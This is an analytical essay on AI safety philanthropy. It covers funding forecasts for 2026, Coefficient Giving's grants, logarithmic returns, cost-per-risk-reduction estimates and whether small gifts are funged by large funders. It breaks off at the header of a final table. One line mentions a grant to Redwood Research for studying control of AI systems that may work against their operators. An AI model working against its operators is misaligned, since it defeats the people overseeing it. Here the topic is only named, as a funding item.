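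On these figures, money for AI safety more than tripled in a year. The total barely moved between summer and November, partly because Manifund's revisions happened to offset each other. Manifund cut its forecast for Longview by $150 million, added $100 million for Astralis, and raised its forecasts for the smaller sources by about $110 million.

### Where the forecasts come from

According to its website, Longview had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. Manifund doubled the $177 million increase to estimate about $350 million for the whole year, assuming that Longview would direct as much in the second half as in the first. If a single large gift in the spring made up much of the increase, that assumption would be badly wrong. The November figure of $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

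Even Longview's past giving is uncertain. In a fundraising post for its public fund, Longview reported directing over $50 million in 2025. A staff member later put the figure at over $60 million, and a job advertisement in August listed over $75 million across all of Longview's causes.

Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is closer to a guess. The foundation is a nonprofit whose board controls OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that its stake in the company was valued at $130 billion. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and planned to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. Manifund picked a number between those two spending figures. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants.

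Much of that money may also have little to do with existential risk. The resilience programme covers biosecurity and independent testing of AI models, but also the effects of AI on young people. Outside the programme, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. These may be excellent grants, but they would make the foundation's total giving a poor measure of its giving to AI safety.

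Macroscopic plans to give at most $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare. Astralis had "mobilized" over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is much firmer because it comes from a list of 115 recommended grants.

### Checking the billion

More than half of the November total is a single round figure for Coefficient Giving. Manifund took it from a job advertisement posted in May by Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he expected Coefficient to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants during the year, plus more from other donors it advises.

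Later evidence mostly supports him. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher mainly because it adds $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

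An outsider can confirm only about half of the billion. By mid-October, Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026 from the two funds that Manifund counts. Manifund found three large grants missing from the lists:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions;
- more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators;
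- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

These bring the visible total to about $527 million. Some of the rest may be grants that Coefficient has made but not yet published.

The billion also has to fit into Coefficient's overall giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes this year. But GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes another billion for global health, and Coefficient had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September. Together with the first billion, these commitments exceed $2 billion before any spending on farm animals or economic growth. Either the $2 billion figure is too low, or some of the commitments are for later years.

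At least some of the money Coefficient has committed is for later years. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is getting $68 million over three. If Coefficient counts a three-year grant in full in 2026, its commitments could fall in 2027 without any organisation having less to spend.

### Money that appears twice

Some money appears in more than one row. If Coefficient gives $1 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and BlueDot divides it among people who want to move into AI safety, both organisations would report $1 million in grants, and adding the rows would give $2 million.

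The known overlaps are small. Coefficient supports BlueDot, and Manifund expects BlueDot to give out about $11 million this year. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given about $2.8 million through Manifund's website, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient's money, these overlaps would add up to about $16 million, or less than 1% of the total.

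Treating every row as an independent funder is a bigger mistake. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. On the November figures, Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but the field's dependence on Moskovitz falls less.

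The total for 2026 could be anywhere between about $1 billion and $1.85 billion. The lower figure comes from counting only the $527 million visible from Coefficient, $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $60 million from Astralis, and assuming that Longview and Macroscopic give no more than they did in 2025. Funding has grown even by that estimate, which is nearly twice the 2025 total.

### What the list leaves out

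The largest omission is probably the safety teams inside AI companies. As an invented example, if the companies together employed 500 safety researchers and spent $1 million a year on each for pay and computing, the $500 million total would come second on Manifund's list. It isn't obvious how much of this spending should count, because some safety work makes a product more reliable, and a company would pay for that even if it had no interest in preventing a catastrophe. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy has a role partly because people may not want companies to regulate themselves.

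Companies also announce large gifts of their own products. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised cybersecurity tools, training and support for organisations such as water utilities and community banks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. In October the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Adding both to Manifund's total would increase it by two thirds. But the help may cost the companies much less than they say it is worth, and a utility that comes to depend on OpenAI's tools may become a paying customer.

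Governments pay for some research too. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Part of this overlaps with Manifund's list because Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both contributed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also contributed. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI. These figures exclude what the government institutes spend on their own staff and computing. Berger said these institutes have struggled to keep staff, so their budgets may be a poor guide to how much research they produce.

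Some philanthropy is not counted here because it has different aims. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) reports that the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and others promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI. That is about $100 million a year, as much as Macroscopic hopes to give. But four of Humanity AI's five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and labour, and only the fifth, security, is likely to include much work on catastrophes.

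Manifund has also built a database of individual grants going back more than twenty years. When *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August, it contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding. By 1 November the total was $3.5 billion, partly because Manifund keeps adding old records. An AI system assigns most of the grants to causes, and Manifund's *Trace* includes best guesses for funders that don't report what they give. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, the database has an estimate of $25 million, while the bulletin has a figure of $40 million based on private communications. Manifund publishes both numbers, and the difference between them indicates how rough they are.

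### How much is missing

Whether $1.85 billion is too little depends on the target. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would cost at most $1 billion a year. Philanthropists alone may now be spending more than that, though on different things.

Spending is far below Jones's standard, since even 1% of American national income is about $280 billion a year, or 150 times Manifund's forecast. Depending on which serious analysis a fundraiser or critic cites, the funding gap is therefore either zero or more than 99% of the money needed.

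### Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Coefficient's biosecurity funding has grown almost as fast as its AI safety funding, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. But biosecurity received $138 million less than AI safety in 2024 and will receive several hundred million dollars less in 2026. Governments, however, have always spent far more on biosecurity than on AI safety.

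Small biosecurity projects may have found it harder to get money, even as the total rose. In August, EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it involves AI, because the fund's staff have little expertise in those fields and see fewer opportunities in them. Researchers with new ideas for detecting pathogens can still apply to BlueDot, which offers small biosecurity grants, but those with ideas for surviving a nuclear winter have fewer options.

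Work on nuclear war has gained the least funding. Todd estimated in 2024 that philanthropists gave nuclear security perhaps $30 million a year in total. By then the MacArthur Foundation, once among the largest private funders of this work, had left the field. In late 2025 Longview announced that it had helped to start a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy. Spending all of that in one year would raise Todd's total by a third. Coefficient committed 35 times as much to AI in August alone.

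By Ord's estimates, an AI catastrophe this century is twice as likely as a full-scale nuclear war, but that alone can't justify spending roughly fifty times as much on AI. The spending gap could still be reasonable if humanity is much more likely to recover from a nuclear war than from an AI catastrophe, or if private money can do little to change the policies of nuclear powers. But a donor who thinks nuclear war is about as great an existential risk as AI should expect the best unfunded nuclear projects to be much better than the best unfunded AI projects.

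Climate change attracts far more philanthropy than any of these. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to people who could give at least $250,000 a year, puts climate philanthropy at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies $450 million to $750 million for AI in 2024, which doesn't fit well with the other figures. Manifund counted about that much for 2025, but Coefficient's own AI grants doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the 2024 total was probably lower. Coefficient may have used a broader definition of AI safety.

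The 20-to-1 comparison is also out of date. If climate philanthropy has stayed at its 2023 level and Manifund's forecast is right, climate gets five to eight times as much as AI safety in 2026.

### Whether money is what is short

EA Funds argues that the field now lacks organisations more than money. Many courses and fellowships train researchers, but there are few organisations to hire them with donors' money. Good founders are also scarce, but EA Funds thinks there would be more if starting an organisation were less risky. Someone with a safe job may not want to spend months fundraising, but might try if offered $25,000 for a pilot project.

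EA Funds stands to gain from this argument, since its Transformative AI Fund makes small early grants and is trying to raise more than its initial $1 million or so. The fund had not published any grants by 1 November, so donors can't yet judge its choices.

The best example in its favour comes from another fundraiser. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2023 four people used $143,000 to get a research group called Timaeus started. Timaeus grew and merged with Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient. So a small grant can help create an organisation that is able to use a very large grant. But Manifund chose this example from several years of grants because it had turned out well, and Timaeus is only one part of Resolution.

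Coefficient's behaviour is better evidence. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million to people who want to start AI safety organisations. A funder with plenty of good organisations to choose from would have little reason to advertise for founders. Coefficient also wrote that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

Some evidence points against a general shortage of organisations to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. More money was available because Moskovitz had joined as a second funder, and the evaluators evidently found enough projects they considered worth funding.

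Muehlhauser thinks the main shortage is of people who can choose grants. He expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away just under $35 million in its whole existence. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the money that person would have granted usually stays in an account for another year.

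One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund brings in part-time evaluators who spend a month or two giving money to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

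Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient likes can still have an unmet budget for several reasons. It may want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient. Some of its plans may be good but fall below Coefficient's funding bar. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone at Coefficient to look at its request. He added that much of his team's work is now deciding which organisations should exist and finding people to start them, which takes far more time than answering applications.

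His answer is convincing about why the gaps exist, but it also shows that a shortage of grantmakers doesn't explain all of them. An organisation that wants to depend less on Coefficient needs money from somebody else, and Coefficient can't solve that by hiring more grantmakers.

Slow procedures also caused part of the shortage of grantmakers. By September, Coefficient had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its AI commitments in August were slightly larger than in all of 2025. Coefficient still says staff time is its main limit. It will take years to find out whether the faster decisions were good.

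Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed, doubts that evaluation time is the largest bottleneck. He thinks the field most needs to get better at noticing and acting on important considerations that others have underrated. He considers full-time grantmaking a poor way to develop this ability, so his fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. Parikh wrote this while explaining why he was stepping down, and he gave no data to support it.

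But Coefficient has described making just this kind of mistake. In its 2025 appeal, it admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI systems were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for such research. That fund has about one full-time employee, while Coefficient now has 217. Hiring more grantmakers wouldn't have helped much if they had all shared the mistaken view.

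Small projects in the field are still short of money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a trial round of $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, as part of a search for funders. The round drew 581 applications and reviewers endorsed 91, but the money ran out after 33 grants averaging about $30,000 each. At that average, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what Manifund expects the whole field to receive this year.

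## What an extra dollar is worth

A reviewer had endorsed each of the 58 projects that went unfunded in that trial round. A donor can't tell from an endorsement whether $30,000 would do more good there than if it bought bed nets, which save a life for about $5,000. To compare the two, she needs an estimate of what an extra dollar achieves, which people in this field usually calculate by multiplying three factors.

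### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours defines the factors as follows, according to *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises its approach. (80,000 Hours calls the first two scale and solvability.)

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

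Multiplying the three factors cancels both percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, just as multiplying miles per gallon by gallons per dollar gives miles per dollar.

In a hypothetical case, a danger has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and the field working on it spends $2 billion a year. Doubling that spending would remove a tenth of the danger, cutting the risk from 10% to 9%. Solving the whole problem would save 800 million lives on average, so solving 1% of it would save 8 million. We assume for now that each 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. A gift of $10,000 increases spending by 0.0005%.

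8,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 400 lives

The formula is true by definition, so it can't by itself show that neglected problems are better places to give. Suppose every extra $20 million solved 1% of a problem, however much others had already spent. In a field with $2 billion, a 1% increase in funding is $20 million and solves 1%. In a field with $200 million, a 1% increase is $2 million and solves 0.1%. The smaller field is ten times as neglected but a tenth as tractable, so a dollar does the same good in both.

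Neglectedness matters only if returns diminish, that is, if the first million dollars achieves more than the hundredth million. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. This criticism is fair when someone counts neglectedness in a cause's favor without giving a reason to think the easy work gets done first.

### Why each doubling might do the same good

The usual argument about how quickly returns diminish comes from a series of essays Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute. He starts with a single problem that would take a certain amount of money to solve and couldn't be partly solved for less. Nobody knows the amount, even to the nearest power of ten. His examples include building an economically efficient fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

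Someone this ignorant has no particular reason to think the problem would cost between $1 million and $2 million to solve rather than between $1 billion and $2 billion. So she should give each doubling of total spending about the same chance of success. If the plausible costs run from $1 million to $1 trillion (again invented), there are about twenty doublings. Each has a 5% chance of success, but the first costs $1 million and the last costs $500 billion.

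In general, if the plausible costs run from x to y, the chance that one more dollar solves the problem when the total is z is

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling z halves the chance.

This is the estimated chance before anyone starts work. Once people have spent z without success, they know that the cost is more than z, and the chance for the next dollar goes up because fewer possible costs remain. Near the top of the range, this gives silly answers. After $500 billion has been spent without success, the model implies that the next $500 billion is certain to succeed, but only because of its starting assumption that $1 trillion would be enough. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

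Cotton-Barratt argues that roughly the same rule applies to a research field, which contains many problems. Imagine three problems that cost $1 million each to solve, three that cost $10 million each and three that cost $100 million each, all equally beneficial. Solving the first group costs $3 million, the second $30 million and the third $300 million. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys about the same benefit as the previous tenfold increase, and each doubling buys about the same benefit as the previous doubling.

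Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. In one of his spreadsheet examples, they know nothing about this and spread their effort equally over 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort reduces the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 if returns were exactly logarithmic, because the last few problems get more and more of the effort. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

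There is some evidence of logarithmic returns in real fields. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen at a roughly steady rate while the resources going into them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though he accepts that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher noticed the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978.

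The argument for fields assumes that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable and that no single discovery outweighs all the others. Both assumptions are doubtful for existential risk. If one breakthrough would make advanced AI safe and nothing else matters much, the field is a single problem of unknown difficulty. Each doubling of funding still raises the chance of success by about the same amount, but a donor's money will most likely achieve nothing.

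### A gift of $10,000

Logarithmic returns change the answer in the invented case. The first dollars of a doubling do more than the last ones, so the next $10,000 is worth more than the 400 lives that the straight-line calculation gave. If doubling a $2 billion field cuts extinction risk by 1 percentage point, the gift cuts it by

0.01 × $10,000 ÷ (0.693 × $2 billion) ≈ 0.00000007

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This is about 1 chance in 14 million. Multiplied by 8 billion people, it comes to about 580 lives, or $17 per life. The calculation counts only people alive today and leaves out all future generations.

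The table shows how many lives the gift saves on average if a doubling has a different effect, and if the field has grown tenfold.

| Cut in extinction risk from doubling the field | Field spends $2 billion | Field spends $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 580 | 58 |
| 0.1 points | 58 | 6 |
| 0.01 points | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.0035 points | 2 | 0.2 |

The same $10,000 spent on bed nets would save two lives. The research would therefore save as many lives per dollar as bed nets, in expectation, if doubling a $2 billion field cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0035 percentage points, or 1 chance in 29,000. If the field were $20 billion, doubling it would have to cut the risk by about 0.035 percentage points.

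Nobody has useful intuitions about chances as small as one in 29,000, so we can't conclude that another $2 billion would help that much just because it sounds easy. A person who feels sure that the money would help "at least a little" could mean 0.1 percentage points, which would make the gift about 30 times better than bed nets, or 0.0001 percentage points, which would make it about 35 times worse.

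The size of the field is easier to estimate but still ambiguous. The example uses one year's spending, while Cotton-Barratt means everything people have put into a problem so far. For AI safety, Manifund's database lists about $3.5 billion in total. If doubling that total would also cut the risk by 1 point, the gift saves about 330 lives instead of 580.

The value of an extra dollar also depends on future spending because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, research that nobody does now will probably get done later. If other donors raise the total to $20 billion before the danger arrives, a gift today may mostly bring forward work they would have paid for anyway. A donor who expects this should use the right-hand column of the table even though the field is still small. She should use the left-hand column if she thinks today's work can't wait.

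On this model, the tripling of AI safety money between 2025 and 2026 cut the value of an extra dollar by about two thirds, unless the work also became more tractable. It may have, since researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in AI systems that didn't exist a few years ago. But a fundraiser who uses an estimate from 2021 or even 2025 should say how the field has changed since.

### What people have estimated

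Published estimates usually give the cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction would save 800,000 of the people alive today on average. Saving that many lives with bed nets would cost $4 billion, so a donor who cares only about present people should prefer existential risk work if it can achieve the same reduction for less.

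Many of the numbers people cite go back to 2021, when a researcher who posts as Linch asked on the EA Forum how much money effective altruists should be willing to spend to avert a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. His own answer was $100 million to $1 billion, based on his gut feeling about the available grants.

SoGive, which advises donors, later collected the answers in *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?* Most were between $25 million and $10 billion, and the median was $1 billion. One person got $34 million to $340 million by assuming that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants and then working backwards. He himself called this method wrong.

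These estimates fall well short of a survey of grantmakers, since people could read each other's answers before giving their own and at least one later set of estimates started from Linch's figure. Linch warned in 2022 that his numbers weren't robust and that he was worried about others building on them. SoGive quoted his warning and then proposed the median, about £750 million, as its tentative standard for a good longtermist charity. It also said that the estimates weren't robust enough for the most important decisions and recommended a proper survey.

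The question also asked what a reduction in risk is worth, which is different from what it costs. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster whom SoGive commissioned to study the subject, thinks confusing the two has inflated valuations of longtermist projects. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, he points out that he would pay $6,000 for good headphones if he had to, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Open Philanthropy once used $20 billion per 0.01 points when deciding whether existential risk work could beat global health. Even if a funder would accept that price, it would be foolish to pay it if others offer the same reduction for $100 million.

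Sempere bases his own estimate of the cost on the whole AI safety community. He guesses that it has reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, that it has between 300 and 10,000 members, and that each has cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. Dividing the total cost by the reduction gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage points, with a median of $27 million.

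The average cost in the same model is $94 billion, about 3,500 times the median, because in some of the model's cases the community achieves almost nothing and the cost per unit is enormous. The average amount of risk that a dollar removes is more useful to a donor than either figure. In Sempere's model, it is 0.136 hundredths of a point per million dollars, or about $7 million for each 0.01 points. The work could therefore look hopeless or like a spectacular bargain, depending on which of the two averages a reader saw.

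Sempere also suggests two limits. Funders should eagerly accept anything that costs less than about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points, because at that price the community could remove all existential risk with the money it has. They should reject anything above about $3 billion, roughly the price if tens of millions of people worked for decades on a threat that was otherwise certain to destroy humanity. The upper limit is more than 500 times the lower one, so the two will identify only very good and very bad projects.

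Small changes in assumptions account for most of the disagreement elsewhere. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by 1%. Its author guesses that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, and uses Ord's 10% estimate of that risk.

$100 million × 30 ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life

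This treats the 1% as a share of the risk, so the risk falls from 10% to 9.9%. The author wasn't sure that 80,000 Hours meant this. If it meant a whole percentage point, the cost is $37.50 per life. For biological risks, the same post estimates $1,000 to $10,000 per life and settles on the optimistic end.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also assumes that money can remove 1% of the risk, but it starts from a total risk of 1% and assumes the reduction costs $1 billion a year for a century. The total cost is 33 times as high and the fall in risk is a tenth as large, so reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $100 billion instead of $300 million. The post estimates an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, which is far worse than the best global health charities.

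*Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks 73 rich philanthropists by the good their donations do. The site's estimate for reducing AI risk is $137 per life, counting effects over the next 100 years. The developer acknowledges that AI models did most of the research, that users can't see the prompts behind it, and that the site doesn't distinguish the average dollar from the marginal one. Because of that last omission, the estimate is a poor guide to giving now that the field has tripled in size.

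*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that one more early-career researcher does as much good as a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. If employing that person cost $200,000, the money would do at least ten times as much good as it would at those charities. The author meant the assumptions to be conservative but endorses the result only as a demonstration of what they imply.

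The table converts some of these estimates to a common scale. The Rethink Priorities row is based on the default settings of that research organisation's model, which Sempere says give a 0.6-point reduction for $8 billion to $20 billion. He converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per 0.01 points, but dividing by 60 gives $133 million to $333 million.

| Estimate | Cost of 0.01 points | Present lives saved by $10,000 |
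|---|---|---|
| Sempere, AI safety research (median) | $27 million | 300 |
| *Introducing Impact List*, AI risk | about $110 million | 73 |
| Rethink Priorities' default settings | $133 million to $333 million | 24 to 60 |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, AI risk | $300 million | 27 |
| Forum answers collected by SoGive (median) | $1 billion | 8 |
| Same value as bed nets | $4 billion | 2 |
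| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | $100 billion | 0.08 |

The highest and lowest costs differ by a factor of almost 4,000. Most of the rows show better value than bed nets, but the estimates aren't independent. The people who made them mostly belong to the same movement, read the same forum and borrow each other's inputs, such as Ord's 10%.

### Why no experiment can settle it

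GiveWell can rely on trials in which some villages received bed nets and others didn't, after which researchers counted the deaths. Existential risk programmes can't be tested this way. To tell reliably whether a programme had cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, a researcher would need about 13,500 Earths with the programme and another 13,500 without it. We have only one, and its survival through the century would do little to show which estimate in the table is most accurate.

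Smaller questions are easier to test. Sempere suggests looking at intermediate results, such as research papers, new insights, contact with policymakers and mentoring. For a training fellowship, he suggests comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out.

Estimates of a programme's effect depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of a programme's 100 fellows are working on AI safety three years later. The programme would probably report the 60. But if 50 out of 100 narrowly rejected applicants are doing the same work, the programme has added about 10 people, and each cost six times as much as its report suggests. Sempere writes that few organisations in this field have used randomisation to measure their effects, and that most projects are too small for a useful trial, though a fellowship could combine several years of applicants.

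The evidence on what funded researchers went on to do is therefore mostly individual stories, such as that of Timaeus, a research group that began with a small grant. These stories don't show how often small grants turn out so well, or what the same people would have done without the money. Even a good study of careers wouldn't resolve the hardest step, because nobody knows how much one more researcher reduces the chance of extinction.

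Funders know more than they publish. A comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* argues that Open Philanthropy and Longview have little reason to release their analyses, because they will get money either way and publishing would expose them to criticism. Evaluators also need thick skin to criticise people in such a small field. As of April 2026, Manifund had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of people who make YouTube videos on AI safety, and was not preparing any others.

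Some charities estimate their own cost-effectiveness, but SoGive expects those estimates to be biased. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people if a nuclear winter blocks out the sun, may be an example. One of its defenders wrote in the comments on *Introducing Impact List* that it was very likely more cost-effective than work on AI risk according to peer-reviewed estimates, but about equally cost-effective according to outside analyses. SoGive thinks outsiders have no clearly reliable way to estimate how much risk a single project removes, and suggests judging whole categories of work instead.

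### Objections to the method

The first dollars spent in a new field may do less good than later ones, contrary to what logarithmic returns imply. The first researchers may spend years working out what the questions are, and a lone researcher has nobody to check her work. In a discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one commenter doubted that AI safety has any easy problems to solve first, because researchers haven't yet agreed on its basic concepts. Another expected logarithmic returns at nearly every level of funding, with perhaps slightly increasing returns over the first $100 million or the first 100 people.

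Large fixed costs cause the same problem. A vaccine for a new virus requires a discovery, whose cost nobody can predict, and then billions of doses at a fairly predictable cost. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million can't protect the world, because neither sum would pay for the doses. Cotton-Barratt says his rule fails for projects like this, which combine an unknown difficulty with a large amount of routine work.

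For AI safety, this objection mostly no longer applies. The field passed $100 million long ago, so its returns are probably diminishing. They may diminish more slowly than under the logarithmic rule, though. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in various fields with the total number of contributors. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. If progress in AI safety follows a square root, and doubling the field again cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, a $10,000 gift would save about 480 lives now and about 150 after the field grows tenfold. Under the logarithmic rule, the figures would be 580 and 58. Cotton-Barratt notes that counting good researchers is only a rough way to measure progress.

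The objection is more serious for nuclear war, where philanthropic funding is still well under $100 million a year. If returns there are increasing, a lone donor may achieve little, but her gift makes the next one more useful.

A second worry is that a problem may be neglected because it's hopeless. Perhaps no amount of research can make AI systems safe once they are much more intelligent than humans, or perhaps companies would ignore the results. A donor can account for this by multiplying the estimated number of lives saved by the chance that the problem is tractable. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI safety research can't help, her estimate falls from 580 lives to 58, which is still far more than bed nets would save. Bed nets would do better only if she were more than 99.6% sure that the research would fail.

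That reply works only if the original estimate of 1 percentage point was conditional on success being possible. Many people who guess at the effect of a doubling have already allowed for the chance of failure and shouldn't do so twice. Multiplying by a probability also can't account for work that makes things worse. Someone who thinks AI safety research may have sped up the development of dangerous systems has to subtract that harm, which could make the total negative.

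The most damaging objection is that a donor who picks the project with the highest estimate tends to pick one that evaluators have overestimated. Suppose that 100 projects would each save exactly five lives with $10,000, but the evaluators' estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Some project will appear to save 50 lives. A donor who picks it will expect to save 50 lives but save only five, even if every evaluator was honest. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

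Errors in these estimates also affect comparisons between causes, because the causes with the vaguest evidence will tend to have the highest estimates. An estimate for AI safety could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, whereas the estimate for bed nets can't be that far off because they have been through many trials.

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards what a typical charity achieves, and to move it further when the evidence is weaker. Suppose a typical charity saves 0.1 lives with $10,000, and an estimate for AI safety is 580 lives, or 5,800 times as many. If the donor trusts the estimate and her starting assumption equally, she should go halfway between them in ratio terms, which means multiplying 0.1 by the square root of 5,800, or about 76. She should then expect 7.6 lives, almost four times as many as bed nets would save. If she gives the estimate a tenth of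 the weight, she should expect 0.24 lives and buy the bed nets. On these numbers, AI safety is the better choice if the estimate deserves more than about 35% of the weight.

She can't use a formula to determine whether it does. But she could give an estimate more weight if, for example, its inputs came from people who hadn't read each other's answers, or it drew on a follow-up of rejected applicants as well as successful ones. Both improvements would cost very little compared with what the field now receives.

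## Whether a small gift changes anything

All these estimates depend on a gift increasing the research's total funding. But more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety now comes from Coefficient Giving, and a funder that large can unintentionally cancel out a small gift. If Coefficient is ready to cover whatever a research group can't raise elsewhere, a $1,000 gift to the group doesn't change its budget and instead saves $1,000 for Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer.

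Giving to a group that Coefficient has turned down may be no better. Coefficient's staff have probably studied the group for longer than the donor could, and decided that the money would do more good elsewhere. On this view, no good project needs small donors. A donor who did find a good project that Coefficient had overlooked should write about it publicly, so that Coefficient could fund it.

This argument stops some people from giving at all. One donor set aside a tenth of every paycheck in 2025, as in earlier years, but couldn't decide where to send any of it. Large institutions make up the shortfall when the best malaria charities raise too little, so a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation had begun to look like a subsidy for Moskovitz. The donor wanted to save lives that nobody else would save, but felt that the movement had stopped helping ordinary members look for neglected charities.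 The donor also considered paying for their own weekly meetups, but it seemed suspicious that the best use of the money would be something they already loved doing.

### What happens to the freed money

Benjamin Todd tried to answer this kind of discouragement in 2021, after his own writing about a funding overhang had contributed to it. He imagined a $1,000 gift to CHAI, an AI safety research centre that Open Philanthropy supported. Either CHAI ends up with $1,000 more, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less and spends the money on something else. Todd argued that in both cases the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 Open Philanthropy gives away. A small donor could therefore do roughly as much good per dollar as a foundation full of professional researchers by reading its list of grants and adding to them.

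Todd's argument is right as long as the foundation spends the freed money well. The share of its face value that a gift keeps is

(1 − p) + p × k

where p is the probability that the large funder would have paid, and k is the good its freed money does compared with the same sum spent on the original project. Suppose the funder would have paid with probability 0.8, and its freed money does 70% as much good elsewhere.

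0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

A $1,000 gift then does as much good as $760 would without a large funder. If the freed money does only 10% as much good, that figure falls to $280.

| Chance that the large funder would have paid | Freed money does 10% as much good | Freed money does 40% as much good | Freed money does 70% as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
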